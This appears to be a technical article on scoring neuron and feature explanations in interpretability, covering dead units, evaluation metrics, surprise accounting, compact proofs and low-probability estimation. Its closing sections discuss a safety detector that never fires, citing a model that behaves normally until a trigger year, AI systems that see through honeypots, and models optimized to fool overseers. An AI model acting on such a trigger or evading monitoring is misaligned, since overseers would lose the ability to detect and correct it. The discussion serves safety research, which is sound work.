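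A dead ReLU unit outputs zero on every input in the dataset, so replacing its output with zero, its average, or its value on another input from the dataset leaves the network unchanged. An ablation on that dataset cannot show what the unit would do if some other input activated it.

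## Scoring an explanation of a unit that is rarely or never active

An ablation shows whether a network depends on a unit, but most published explanations of units are short descriptions of when the unit is active. Researchers score a description by using it to predict the unit's activations and comparing the predictions with the real ones. This works well for units that are active fairly often. When a unit is active on only one token in 10,000, several popular scores don't distinguish a good description from a poor one, and when the unit is dead, most of these scores are undefined.

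### Six scores for the same unit

Oikarinen and colleagues showed that the scores in 19 earlier studies, though they look very different, all compare two lists. One list has the unit's activation on each input, and the other has a number for how well the description fits that input. The second list can come from human raters, a labelled dataset or a language model. An input can be a whole picture, a whole text or a single token.

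Most scores reduce both lists to yes or no. A *hit* is a token that fits the description and activates the unit. A *false alarm* fits the description but doesn't activate the unit, and a *miss* activates the unit but doesn't fit the description.

- Accuracy is the share of all tokens for which the prediction is right.
- Recall, precision and IoU, familiar from the pet neuron, are hits / (hits + misses), hits / (hits + false alarms) and hits / (hits + misses + false alarms).
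- AUC is the CHIVE study's AUROC, applied here to a random active token and a random inactive one. A tie counts as half.
- Correlation uses the numbers themselves. For activations a and predictions c with averages ā and c̄, it is Σ(a − ā)(c − c̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² Σ(c − c̄)²). It is 1 when the two lists rise and fall exactly in step and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

Some papers treat the unit as a detector for the concept, instead of treating the description as a predictor of the unit. This swaps precision and recall, so the two terms can mean different things in different papers.

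Suppose a unit has activation 1 on 100 of 1,000,000 tokens and 0 on the rest. One description of the unit is "never active". Another matches 1,000 tokens, including all 100 that activate the unit, so it has 100 hits, 900 false alarms and no misses.

| Description | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | IoU | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Never active" | 99.99% | 0 | 0/0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0/0 |
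| Fits 1,000 tokens, including all 100 | 99.91% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.32 |

If a unit is active on 100 of a million tokens, and a broad description fits those 100 plus 900 inactive ones, "never active" has higher accuracy than the broad description because it is right about all 999,900 inactive tokens. AUC ranks the broad description higher, but gives it a nearly perfect score. Each active token ties with 900 inactive tokens and beats the other 999,000, so the AUC is (999,000 + 450) / 999,900. Only precision, IoU and correlation show that the broad description is wrong about nine of every ten tokens it fits.

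A precision of 0.1 is still useful here. A random token activates the unit one time in 10,000, while a token that fits the description activates it one time in 10. The description therefore narrows the search by a factor of 1,000, which may help someone find a more exact rule.

### When the unit is dead

If the unit is never active on the million tokens, there are no hits or misses, so recall is 0/0 for every description. Correlation is also 0/0 because a list of zeros doesn't vary, and AUC is 0/0 because there is no active token to draw. Precision and IoU are 0 for any description that fits at least one token, and 0/0 for "never active". Accuracy is the only one of the six measures that gives "never active" a score, which is 100%.

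That is correct for this dataset but not very informative, because accuracy barely distinguishes a dead unit from a rarely active one. The same description scored 99.99% for the unit with 100 activations.

A common way to decide which inputs count as active is to take a fixed share of them, such as the 5% with the highest activations, as Oikarinen and colleagues typically do. This also fails for the unit in the example, because any cutoff above zero selects at most 100 tokens and a cutoff of zero selects all one million. One can choose a smaller share for a rarely active unit, and Oikarinen and colleagues do tune the share on a small set of units. But a dead ReLU unit has the same activation on every input, so the only sensible choices are to select all the inputs or none.

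### Two tests for the scores themselves

A good score should fall when a correct description becomes too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks. The *missing labels test* randomly removes about half of the inputs from the set that a correct description fits. The *extra labels test* adds random inputs to that set until it is about twice its original size.

The table shows the effect of both changes on a perfect description of the example unit. The description starts with a score of 1 on every measure. After the first change, it fits 50 tokens, all of them active. After the second, it fits 200 tokens, of which 100 are active.

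| Score | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.99995 | 0.9999 |
| Recall | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.99995 |
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Recall doesn't count false alarms and precision doesn't count misses, however often the unit is active. Accuracy and AUC fail because the unit is rarely active. If a unit is active on a share p of inputs, removing half the labels lowers accuracy by p/2, which is 0.25 for a unit active on half of inputs but only 0.00005 for one active on 0.01% of them. Doubling the labels lowers AUC by p / (2(1 − p)), which also shrinks towards zero with p. IoU falls to 0.5 in both tests whatever p is, because it leaves out inputs that neither fit the description nor activate the unit.

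Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on real units from vision and language models and on simulated units that matched a concept exactly. The simulated units were active on as many as about half of inputs and as few as one in 10,000, the rate in the example. A scoring method passed if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by more than 0.001 in more than 90% of cases in both tests, for both real and simulated units.

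Only five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and AUPRC. Cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting the averages. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold for counting a prediction as a yes varies. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU.

On the real units, accuracy detected the missing labels in only 24% of cases and the extra labels in 70%. AUC detected them in 95% and 59% of cases, respectively, and correlation detected both in more than 99%.

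Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra labels test with real broader categories instead of random additions and got almost the same results. The broader categories might better match the mistakes people make. A person who describes a dog neuron as an "animal" neuron has added cats and horses rather than arbitrary pictures.

They also tested how well each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones for units whose role they already knew, mostly the final units of image classifiers. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0, correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, IoU 0.81, accuracy 0.72 and recall 0.67. Hidden units may behave differently from final ones, so this ranking is weaker evidence than the results of the two tests, which follow from the formulas.

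Passing these tests is a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes, but adding a constant to every activation changes the score, so it is a doubtful choice for units whose activation never quite reaches zero. The tests also assume that the unit is sometimes active, because halving an empty set of labels leaves it unchanged. None of the five metrics that pass gives any score to the explanation "never active" for a dead unit.

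### Sampling only top and random examples

Nobody checks a description against a million tokens by hand. In many studies, human raters instead judge whether the description fits the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. This measures only recall, so the description "text" would score highly for every unit in a language model.

The best-known automated method for scoring explanations comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills et al., OpenAI, 2023), which described about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron from texts that activated it, then used the description to *simulate* the neuron by predicting its activation on each token of other texts. The score was the correlation between the simulated and real activations.

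Correlation passes both tests, but the choice of texts made the scores unreliable. Bills and colleagues used ten excerpts per neuron, five with very high activations and five random ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of an error that such a sample can miss. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If 1% of excerpts in the corpus contain "2001", the chance of finding it in at least one of the five random excerpts is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. In the other 95% of cases, no excerpt exposes the mistake and the description can get a perfect score.

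Oikarinen and colleagues confirmed the bias by computing correlation on 25 top examples and 25 random ones. With this sample, correlation detected the extra labels on only 60% of the real units, down from more than 99%. For simulated units active on one input in 10,000, it detected them in 0.1% of trials.

Huang and colleagues measured how much this mattered for the descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. They tested a random 300 of the about 1,700 neurons (0.6%) whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. To look for false alarms, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put them into sentences. To look for misses, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description fitted it.

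Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron described as active on days of the week was active on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Another, described as active on reflexive pronouns, was active on "themselves" but not on "herself". Among these 300 neurons, those with higher scores from GPT-4 did not have higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1), but all of their GPT-4 scores were above 0.8, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range.

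For some purposes, the descriptions are slightly better than these figures suggest. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, whereas Bills and colleagues said only that a description scoring above 0.8 covered most of the neuron's strongest activity. The low precision is harder to excuse, because a description of strong activity should still exclude words on which the neuron is off. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues found no evidence that changing a neuron's activation changed the model's behaviour in the way the neuron's description implied.

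#### Correcting the sample

Researchers can oversample active tokens and then correct for it by weighting. For the unit in the example, suppose a sample contains all 100 active tokens and 100 random inactive ones. Each inactive token in the sample represents 9,999 in the dataset, so it should get 9,999 times the weight of an active one.

The correction removes the bias in the count of false alarms but leaves the count very noisy. The broad description has a true precision of 0.1, with 900 false alarms among 999,900 inactive tokens. There is a 91% chance that the sample contains none of these false alarms, in which case the estimated precision is 1. If the sample contains one, the estimate drops to 100 / (100 + 9,999), or about 0.01.

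Sampling tokens that fit the description, as Huang and colleagues did, is more efficient. Of 100 random tokens that fit the broad description, about 10 would activate the unit, which is enough for a reasonable estimate of precision. But such tokens are hard to find, because labelling a whole corpus takes a lot of work and invented sentences may not resemble ordinary text. Treating the rest of the corpus as text that doesn't fit will also mislabel some of it. Oikarinen and colleagues found that studies with generated pictures had this problem and mostly used scores that fail the missing labels test, such as the difference between a unit's average activation on generated pictures and on other pictures. They suggest measuring precision on generated inputs and recall on real ones, then combining the two into an F1 score.

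Human ratings are expensive even with a good design. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen (2026) budgeted about $2.20 per neuron-description pair, enough for three raters on each of 180 inputs. The expected error in the correlation was still around 20–25%. If a unit is active on one input in 10,000, a random sample of 180 inputs has less than a 2% chance of including any that activate it.

### Cheaper automatic scores

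Sparse autoencoders raised the number of units to describe from thousands to millions. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) at EleutherAI replaced simulation with easier questions. They reasoned that a feature's activations are nearly all zero, so a description that predicts *whether* it is active captures most of what there is to predict.

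In *detection*, a language model reads a description and judges whether a whole excerpt activates the feature. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the model judges whether the marked tokens are the active ones. *Embedding* scoring turns the description and the excerpts into vectors and checks whether the description is closer to the excerpts that activate the feature than to those that don't. *Surprisal* scoring checks whether a language model predicts the activating excerpts better after reading the description.

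| Score | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | — | 0.34 |
| Embedding | About $50 | 0.32 |

The costs for simulation, fuzzing and detection are for Llama 3.1 70B with 100 excerpts per feature. Simulating one token at a time, as is necessary with models that don't provide probabilities for the prompt tokens, would cost $18,700. The human ratings cover only 81 features, so small differences between the correlations don't mean much. Writing the descriptions has also become cheap. EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

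Comparing fuzzing and detection scores can be useful because a description that names the right word but not the right context can do well at fuzzing and badly at detection. Paulo and colleagues tested descriptions on active examples from the whole range of activation strengths, ten from each tenth. They found that descriptions written from only the strongest examples were precise but fitted weaker activations poorly. A test on only the strongest examples would have missed this.

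The new scores use equal amounts of active and inactive text. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz*, which is based on this work, uses 100 contexts of each kind and averages the model's classification accuracy on the two. This average is called balanced accuracy, and it fails the extra labels test on rare units.

Suppose predictions made from a description are right on 90% of a unit's active tokens and 99% of its inactive ones, giving a balanced accuracy of 0.945. If the unit is active on only 100 of a million tokens, those predictions include 90 hits and 9,999 false alarms, so their precision is below 0.01. Balanced accuracy is a reasonable way to rule out bad descriptions, since "never active" scores only 0.5, but a high value is weak evidence that a description of a rarely active unit is specific enough.

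#### Scoring the effect instead

Some features are easier to describe by what they make the model write. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that promotes words about reputation but has no simple pattern in the text that activates it. For such features they proposed *intervention scoring*. A model generates text twice from the same prompts, once normally and once with the feature's activation changed. The score is

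S = average of [log p(z | changed text) − log p(z | normal text)],

where z is the description and p is the probability that another language model assigns to it after reading the text. If that model finds "words about reputation" much more likely after the changed text, the score is high.

A large enough change could make the model repeat a single word, which is easy to describe but uninformative. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare changes that shift the model's predictions by the same amount, measured by KL divergence. At equal strength, real features scored higher than features from an untrained autoencoder. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some features that seem impossible to describe may only need a description of their effects.

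Intervention scoring doesn't need text that activates the unit, so one could apply it to a dead unit by switching the unit on artificially. The result would describe what the unit would add to the model's output if something activated it, but it would not be evidence that anything does.

### How dead units change an average

Papers often report one average score for all the features in an autoencoder, and the average depends on how dead features are counted. Simon and colleagues put the share of unused features at 50 to 95% in many networks, especially in biology and vision, so this choice can affect the average more than the quality of the descriptions does.

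Suppose two autoencoders are the same size. In A, 5% of features are dead, and descriptions of the live ones score 0.70 on average. In B, 60% are dead, and descriptions of the live ones score 0.80 on average.

| Treatment of dead features | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Score them 0 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Score "never active" as perfect | 0.72 | 0.92 |

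Leaving dead features out of the average makes sense for measuring how well the descriptions work for live features. But an autoencoder with few live features can then score well if those features happen to be easy to describe. Scoring dead features as zero makes sense for judging how much of the dictionary is useful, but the meaning of zero depends on the metric. A useless description gets zero in correlation but 0.5 in balanced accuracy, so with balanced accuracy a dead feature would count as worse than a live one with a meaningless description. Treating "never active" as a perfect explanation is hard to defend, because the average then rises as more features die.

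The scoring procedures of Paulo and colleagues and of Neuronpedia effectively exclude dead features, because both require 100 active examples and a dead feature has none. This requirement can also exclude features that are rarely active. Huang and colleagues tested only neurons with high scores from GPT-4, which also excludes dead ones.

The better practice is to report the share of dead features separately, along with the text used to measure it. In a Gemma 2 9B autoencoder with 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of features were never active on 10 million tokens of web text split into 256-token pieces. With 1,024-token pieces, the length used to train the autoencoder, the share was 5%. With short pieces from a dataset closer to the autoencoder's training data, it was 1%. If the live features had an average score of 0.80, scoring the dead ones zero would give the same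 autoencoder an average of 0.68, 0.76 or 0.79, depending on the text. Braun and colleagues avoided this problem in their comparison of training goals by listing the number of features in use next to the other results.

### Features described as never firing

Automated descriptions of a unit as dead are sometimes wrong. Neuronpedia lists a feature from an autoencoder for layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that, according to one description, "never activates on any input". The entry also gives an activation density of 0.003%, or about 30 tokens in a million, and a second description that consists only of "%". Another feature from that autoencoder has the same contradiction in its entry, and other features described as never firing have densities of 0.004% and 0.020%.

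In both cases from layer 11, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the "never activates" description at a user's request, using Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* method. This method, adapted from Bills and colleagues, gives the model a list of tokens with their activations. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the other description using Neuronpedia's *np_max-act* method, which gives the model the 24 tokens around the strongest activation.

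The most likely explanation is that the list given to o4-mini contained only zeros, since a reasonable summary of such a list is that the neuron does nothing. It is unclear why the list would contain only zeros. At a density of 0.003%, a random excerpt of 1,000 tokens has a 97% chance of containing no activation, so random text would be enough to cause the mistake. But the method is meant to use text that activates the feature, so the activations may instead have been missing from the data. The density could also have been measured on a different set of texts.

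The method doesn't always fail in this way. o4-mini described another feature of the same autoencoder as responding to common function words, while Gemini described it as "conflict/negative situations". The phrase "No Known Activations" accompanies the features described as dead, but it doesn't show that a feature is dead, because it also accompanies a feature described as "it" and one for references to density.

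A description that calls this feature dead would be 99.997% accurate at the listed density. Its recall would be 0 and its balanced accuracy 0.5, so either metric would be enough to detect the error. An even easier safeguard is to reject any description that calls a feature dead when its recorded density is above zero.

### What a score for an attention head would need

The framework of Oikarinen and colleagues does not cover attention heads. Scoring a description of a head requires choosing a quantity to measure for each pair of positions, such as the attention weight, and the description has to cover both positions. Neuronpedia's *oai_attention-head*, which uses an explainer that OpenAI wrote for its *Transformer Debugger*, produces such descriptions, for example "attends to the token 'iPhone' from the token 'Android'".

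The imbalance is worse when an explanation is scored on pairs of tokens. Suppose that in a text of 1,000 tokens, a head copies information from an earlier word at 20 positions and puts nearly all its attention on the first token at the other 980. The 20 pairs that matter are 0.004% of the 500,500 token pairs.

The attention sink causes a further problem that even a good metric won't solve. Suppose the description "reads from the first token" fits 1,000 pairs, of which 980 have a high weight, and misses 20 other high-weight pairs. Its IoU is 980 / 1,020, or 0.96, even though it leaves out everything useful the head does. Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the corresponding value vector would fix this if the first token's value vector is close to zero. The 980 pairs would then count for almost nothing, and a description would have to predict the other 20 to score well. If the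 first token's value vector is long, the sink is a large part of the head's output and the description deserves some credit.

Existing scores for specific kinds of attention head only partly test an explanation. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread defines the *induction score* as a head's average attention on the token pairs where literal copying would require it. This resembles precision, because it measures whether the head attends where the rule predicts. But a head with a high induction score could still spend most of its attention on something else in texts without repetition.

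Scoring a description on a few strong pairs and a few random weak ones would bring back the sampling bias. Suppose a description fits 1% of all pairs, or about 5,000, including all 20 copying pairs. Five random weak pairs have a 95% chance of containing no false alarms, so the AUC would usually be perfect even though the precision is about 0.004.

Scoring each reading position separately may be more promising. Given the text up to that position, the description would have to predict which earlier position contributes most to the head's output, or that none contributes much. This reduces the number of possible wrong answers from hundreds of thousands to at most a thousand, and it accounts for competition between positions. The prediction that none contributes much would need its own precision and recall. Otherwise, a description that always predicts silence would score well on a head that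 is quiet at 98% of positions.

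## Explaining why a unit stays off

Whether a dead unit will stay off on new inputs depends on why it is off. Describing the unit as "never active" is accurate for every input in the dataset, but it doesn't give that reason.

### Three units with the same record

Two ReLU units take the same two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which always lie between 0 and 1. The first has weights (2, −1) and a bias of −3, so its activation is ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 3). The value before the ReLU is highest when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, where it equals 2 − 0 − 3 = −1. Because the inputs can't leave the range from 0 to 1, this proves that no text can activate the unit.

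The second unit has weights (1, 1) and a bias of −1.5. If both inputs are 1, the value before the ReLU is 0.5 and the unit is active, so it stays off only if the two inputs are never high together. For example, x₁ might measure how formal a text is and x₂ how much slang it contains. The unit could then be off on every text in a large dataset but switch on for a scholarly article about slang.

A third unit has a weight of 3 on another input, x₃, and a bias of −1. The input x₃ is 1 if the text contains a particular code word and 0 otherwise. If the code word never appears in the dataset, the value before the ReLU is −1 on every text in the dataset, but it would be 2 on a text with the word. This is harder to anticipate from the data than the slang case, because formality and slang both vary in the data, so a researcher might think of testing them together. But x₃ is always 0 in the data, and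 only the weight of 3 suggests that it matters.

On a dataset of 1,000 texts, all three units could produce the same list of 1,000 zeros. The zeros are evidence that each unit is rarely active on texts from the same source, but it could still be active often on texts from other sources.

A unit can also stay off because of something earlier in the network. Suppose the second unit's inputs are the attention weights that one head puts on two different positions. Those weights can't add up to more than 1, so the value before the ReLU never exceeds −0.5. The second unit would then be provably inactive too, although nobody could tell from its own weights alone.

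### Surprise accounting

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes a way to measure how much of a fact an explanation accounts for. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit. The total surprise is the surprise of the explanation itself, which counts the things that had to work out for no apparent reason, plus the surprise that remains in the fact given the explanation.

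The worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. Its top and bottom halves receive the same inputs, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
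| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates are also mirrored | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE. Specifying that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, which leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 bits.

The NOT gates in the two halves follow a regular pattern. At the circuit's inputs, exactly one connection in each matching pair has a NOT gate. Further along, either both have one or neither does. Checking 15 pairs takes 15 bits but raises the estimated chance of TRUE only to 0.78, so the total hardly changes. The last step is to notice that the bottom half has an OR wherever the top half has an AND, and the reverse. This takes 7 more bits. Together with the NOT pattern, which barely helped by itself, it shows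 that the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half. One half is therefore always TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

To apply the method to the three units, we need a baseline, which is the probability we would have given each result without an explanation. If we assume a unit is as likely to be on as off, 1,000 zeros carry 1,000 bits.

The first unit's negative bias outweighs its only positive weight, which is enough to explain why the unit stays off. Either could have been larger in magnitude, so stating which one is takes about 1 bit, and after that the unit being off is no surprise.

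The second unit's weights explain much less. If x₁ and x₂ were independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, their sum would exceed 1.5 one time in eight. The unit would then have a 0.875 probability of being off on each text, which leaves 1,000 × log₂(1/0.875) ≈ 193 bits of surprise. That is so much that the assumption about the inputs must be wrong. If both inputs come from one attention head, saying so should take only a few bits and removes the remaining surprise. If the cause is that people rarely mix formal writing with slang, studying the network alone may not reveal it.

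For the third unit, "the code word never appeared" explains all 1,000 zeros while adding little to the total. Together with the weight of 3, it also predicts that the unit will switch on as soon as the word appears. A low total means that we understand why the unit was off, and the same explanation may lead us to expect it to switch on.

How much there is to explain depends on the baseline, which is how often we expect a typical unit to be active. If we expect it to be active on 1% of texts, the same 1,000 zeros carry only 14.5 bits, and an explanation that takes 20 bits to state is worse than none. If we expect it to be active on one text in 10,000, they carry 0.14 bits, and there is practically nothing to explain. Most sparse autoencoder features are rarely active, so a short run of zeros from one of them needs no special explanation.

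#### Small trained networks

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) applies surprise accounting to trained networks. The smallest network it analyzes has 10 parameters and picks the smaller of two numbers, with an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. The possible inputs divide into regions according to which ReLU neurons are on, and ARC checked that the output follows a simple formula in each region. The explanation has a total surprise of about 40 bits, which plausibly matches how selective training had to be in choosing the parameters. But the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so this approach soon becomes impractical.

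ARC has also put substantial effort into a network with 432 parameters that finds the second-largest of ten numbers, and still doesn't fully understand it. For some of its neurons, though, ARC did find out what turns them on and off. The network reads the numbers one at a time, and two of its neurons, which we can call A and B, approximately follow these rules:

- A becomes the sum of the old values of A and B.
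- B becomes ReLU(new number − that sum).

A and B both start at 0. If the numbers are 0.3, 0.9, 0.5 and 1.2, B takes the values 0.3, 0.6, 0 and 0.3. The sum of A and B is always the highest number so far, so B is active only when a new number exceeds the previous highest. On a list in falling order, B would stay off after the first number. Someone who knew this rule could predict exactly which lists would activate B. Most of the network's other neurons have denser connections, and ARC has no comparable account of them.

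### Why proofs give loose bounds

The first unit's proof took one line, but proofs about larger networks are much harder. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to find the largest of several numbers, then proved lower bounds on its accuracy in different ways.

The longest proof checks every possible input and gives the exact accuracy. The shortest proves only that the accuracy is at least 0%, which is true of any network. Among the proofs in between, those that used more of the network's structure gave better bounds for the same length. A short proof with a tight bound is therefore evidence that someone understands the network. But even the best proofs gave looser bounds as they got shorter.

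ARC attributes this to the way proofs treat interactions. A proof has to cover every way in which parts of the network could affect one another, including ways that play no real role, and we have to assume the worst about whatever we don't examine. Suppose a unit's main input and bias add up to −3, and 100 other components each add something between −0.1 and 0.1. In the worst case, they add 10 and the total is 7, so these limits alone don't prove that the unit is off. In a longer proof, we could examine which combinations are possible. If we instead assume that the 100 contributions are independent and evenly spread over that range, their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.58, and the chance that it exceeds 3 is roughly one in ten million.

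Gross and colleagues wrote each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines how to derive one from any crosscoder trained on every layer of a model. The proof bounds the distance between the crosscoder's reconstruction and the real activations at each layer. If the distance is at most ε before a layer, and the layer can stretch distances by a factor of at most K, the distance afterwards is at most K × ε plus any new error. With K = 2 and a new error of 0.1 at each layer, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and 102.3 after ten.

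Part of the new error comes from multiple features acting on the same neuron. The proof predicts each neuron from the feature that affects it most and treats the effects of the others as error. In ordinary crosscoders, that feature accounted for an average of only 30% of the combined size of the effects on a neuron. A training penalty raised this to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction. In one layer of a crosscoder trained this way, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's benefit, compared with 10% without the penalty. Even so, the method gives meaningful bounds only for a single MLP layer, because the errors for the whole model are too large.

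The bound is also needlessly loose for inactive neurons. If the strongest feature brings a neuron's input to −5 and a second feature lowers it to −6, the neuron outputs zero either way. The formula still counts the second feature's effect as an error, because it replaces the ReLU with the absolute value. A proof that first established which neurons are off could leave these terms out.

### Assuming no structure until someone finds it

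ARC supported the work on compact proofs but considers proofs unworkable for large networks, mainly because it is hard to prove that structure is absent. For example, nobody has proved that one in ten digits of π is a 0, though that is the natural estimate if we treat the digits as random.

A *heuristic explanation* uses this kind of reasoning. The person constructing one assumes that quantities are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection, and makes a best guess from the connections found so far. Unlike a proof, the explanation can turn out wrong when someone finds another connection. Interpretability researchers often reason this way already. For example, when they find that an early curve detector activates a later one, they assume no other neuron cancels the effect unless they have found one that does.

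ARC wrote a heuristic explanation for the transformer that finds the largest number. It roughly follows one of the proofs by Gross and colleagues but estimates the error terms instead of assuming the worst case. Its estimates of the model's accuracy were much closer to the true value than the proofs' lower bounds.

ARC's approach also has a strict rule about evidence. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of its researchers, describes the rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour looks like behaviour you have seen. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an extreme case. Suppose a network has 20 yes-or-no inputs, and our only explanation predicts an average output of 0. We run the network on 100 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs and get 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would estimate an average of 1. Under ARC's rule, the estimate is 100 / 1,048,576,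 or about 0.0001, until we find a reason for the 1s.

Under this rule, 1,000 zeros from a dead unit are evidence about those 1,000 inputs only. This seems perverse because a random sample usually resembles the whole. ARC argues that 100 identical results would not happen by chance, so there must be a reason, and a good explanation should include it. An estimate based on that reason could remain accurate for rare or unfamiliar inputs, where a sample is little help.

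The default guess can fail because trained networks have a lot of structure. In the example with 100 small contributions, one earlier feature might drive all of them, so that they rise together. The total could then reach 7 far more often than the estimated one in ten million. ARC conjectures that whenever the default guess fails, there is a reason that a short enough explanation could include.

It may still be impossible to find the reason a unit stays off from the finished network alone. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs. Someone could scramble a network's weights in the same way. ARC therefore wants to record structure as it forms during training, but doesn't yet know how. ARC concedes that its researchers don't fully understand any non-trivial case of such structure,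 and warns that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

### A detector that never fires

Knowing why a unit stays off matters most when the unit should never switch on. For example, a detector could examine everything an AI system does and output 1 if an action is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. ARC suggests that one could build such a detector from existing AI models that carefully investigate each action. The system and the detector together form one large computation that outputs a single number, which we can treat as a unit.

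Suppose the detector outputs 0 on all 10,000 tests. Any of the three reasons from the small examples could explain this. The system may be incapable of causing a catastrophe on any input it could receive. It may cause one only under a combination of conditions that the tests never included. Or it may behave normally until a specific trigger appears. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. That model would pass any number of tests set in 2025 and start to fail in 2032.

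More realistic tests may not settle the question either. AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning contests, argues that a sufficiently capable AI system is unlikely to fall for "honey-pots", situations staged to tempt it into misbehaving. A fourth possible explanation, which has no parallel in the small examples, is that the system took a catastrophic action that the detector wrongly classified as safe. Explaining why the detector stayed off would then require explaining how it classifies actions as well as how the system chooses them.

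### Estimating very small probabilities

If we can't prove that a detector will stay off, we might still estimate how likely it is to fire. *Low probability estimation* is the task of estimating how often a model's output has some property when this happens too rarely to measure by sampling. Adversarial training, a common way to remove bad behaviour, requires finding an input that causes that behaviour. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) proposes estimating the total probability of such inputs instead, which might be possible without finding any of them.

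ARC describes a case in which knowing the model's structure makes it easy to estimate how rarely a detector fires. The detector fires only if three conditions hold. Each holds one time in a million, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent, so the chance that all three hold is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this chance directly by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but about 3 million runs are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately.

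The answer depends heavily on whether the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than if they were independent. Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, points out that such correlations often come from the world and not from the model. For example, a model might become dangerous on prompts that are at once extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. How often such prompts appear depends on whether people who write unkind prompts also write untrue ones.

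ARC is willing to learn facts about the world from samples. It argues that training has heavily optimized the model's parameters to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, but nothing has optimized the world that way. For correlations that are hard to measure, ARC's standard has been to know as much about them as the model does. Matolcsi spent a year trying to understand what this standard means and still could not explain it.

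#### What ARC has achieved so far

The first experiments were discouraging. In transformers with one to four layers, Wu and Hilton's method based on internal activations did better than plain sampling but worse than methods that search for inputs that cause the rare output.

ARC has since had more success with simpler networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied MLPs with random weights and normally distributed inputs. In such a network, how often a first-layer unit is active can be calculated easily, without sampling. Suppose the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and a unit has weights (3, 4) and a bias of −20. Its value before the ReLU then has a mean of −20 and a standard deviation of 5. The unit is active only when this value is at least 4 standard deviations above the mean,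 which happens on about 32 inputs in a million. A sample of 1,000 inputs has a 97% chance of including none that activate the unit.

Later layers are harder because the outputs of a ReLU are not normally distributed and depend on one another. Wu and colleagues keep track of the averages, variances and covariances at each layer, and often of higher-order *cumulants*, which measure how far a distribution is from normal. They use the weights to update all of these from one layer to the next, without running the network on any input. For a fixed number of layers, they prove that their best method needs less computation than sampling for the same accuracy if the network is wide enough. (The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mostly used ReLU.)

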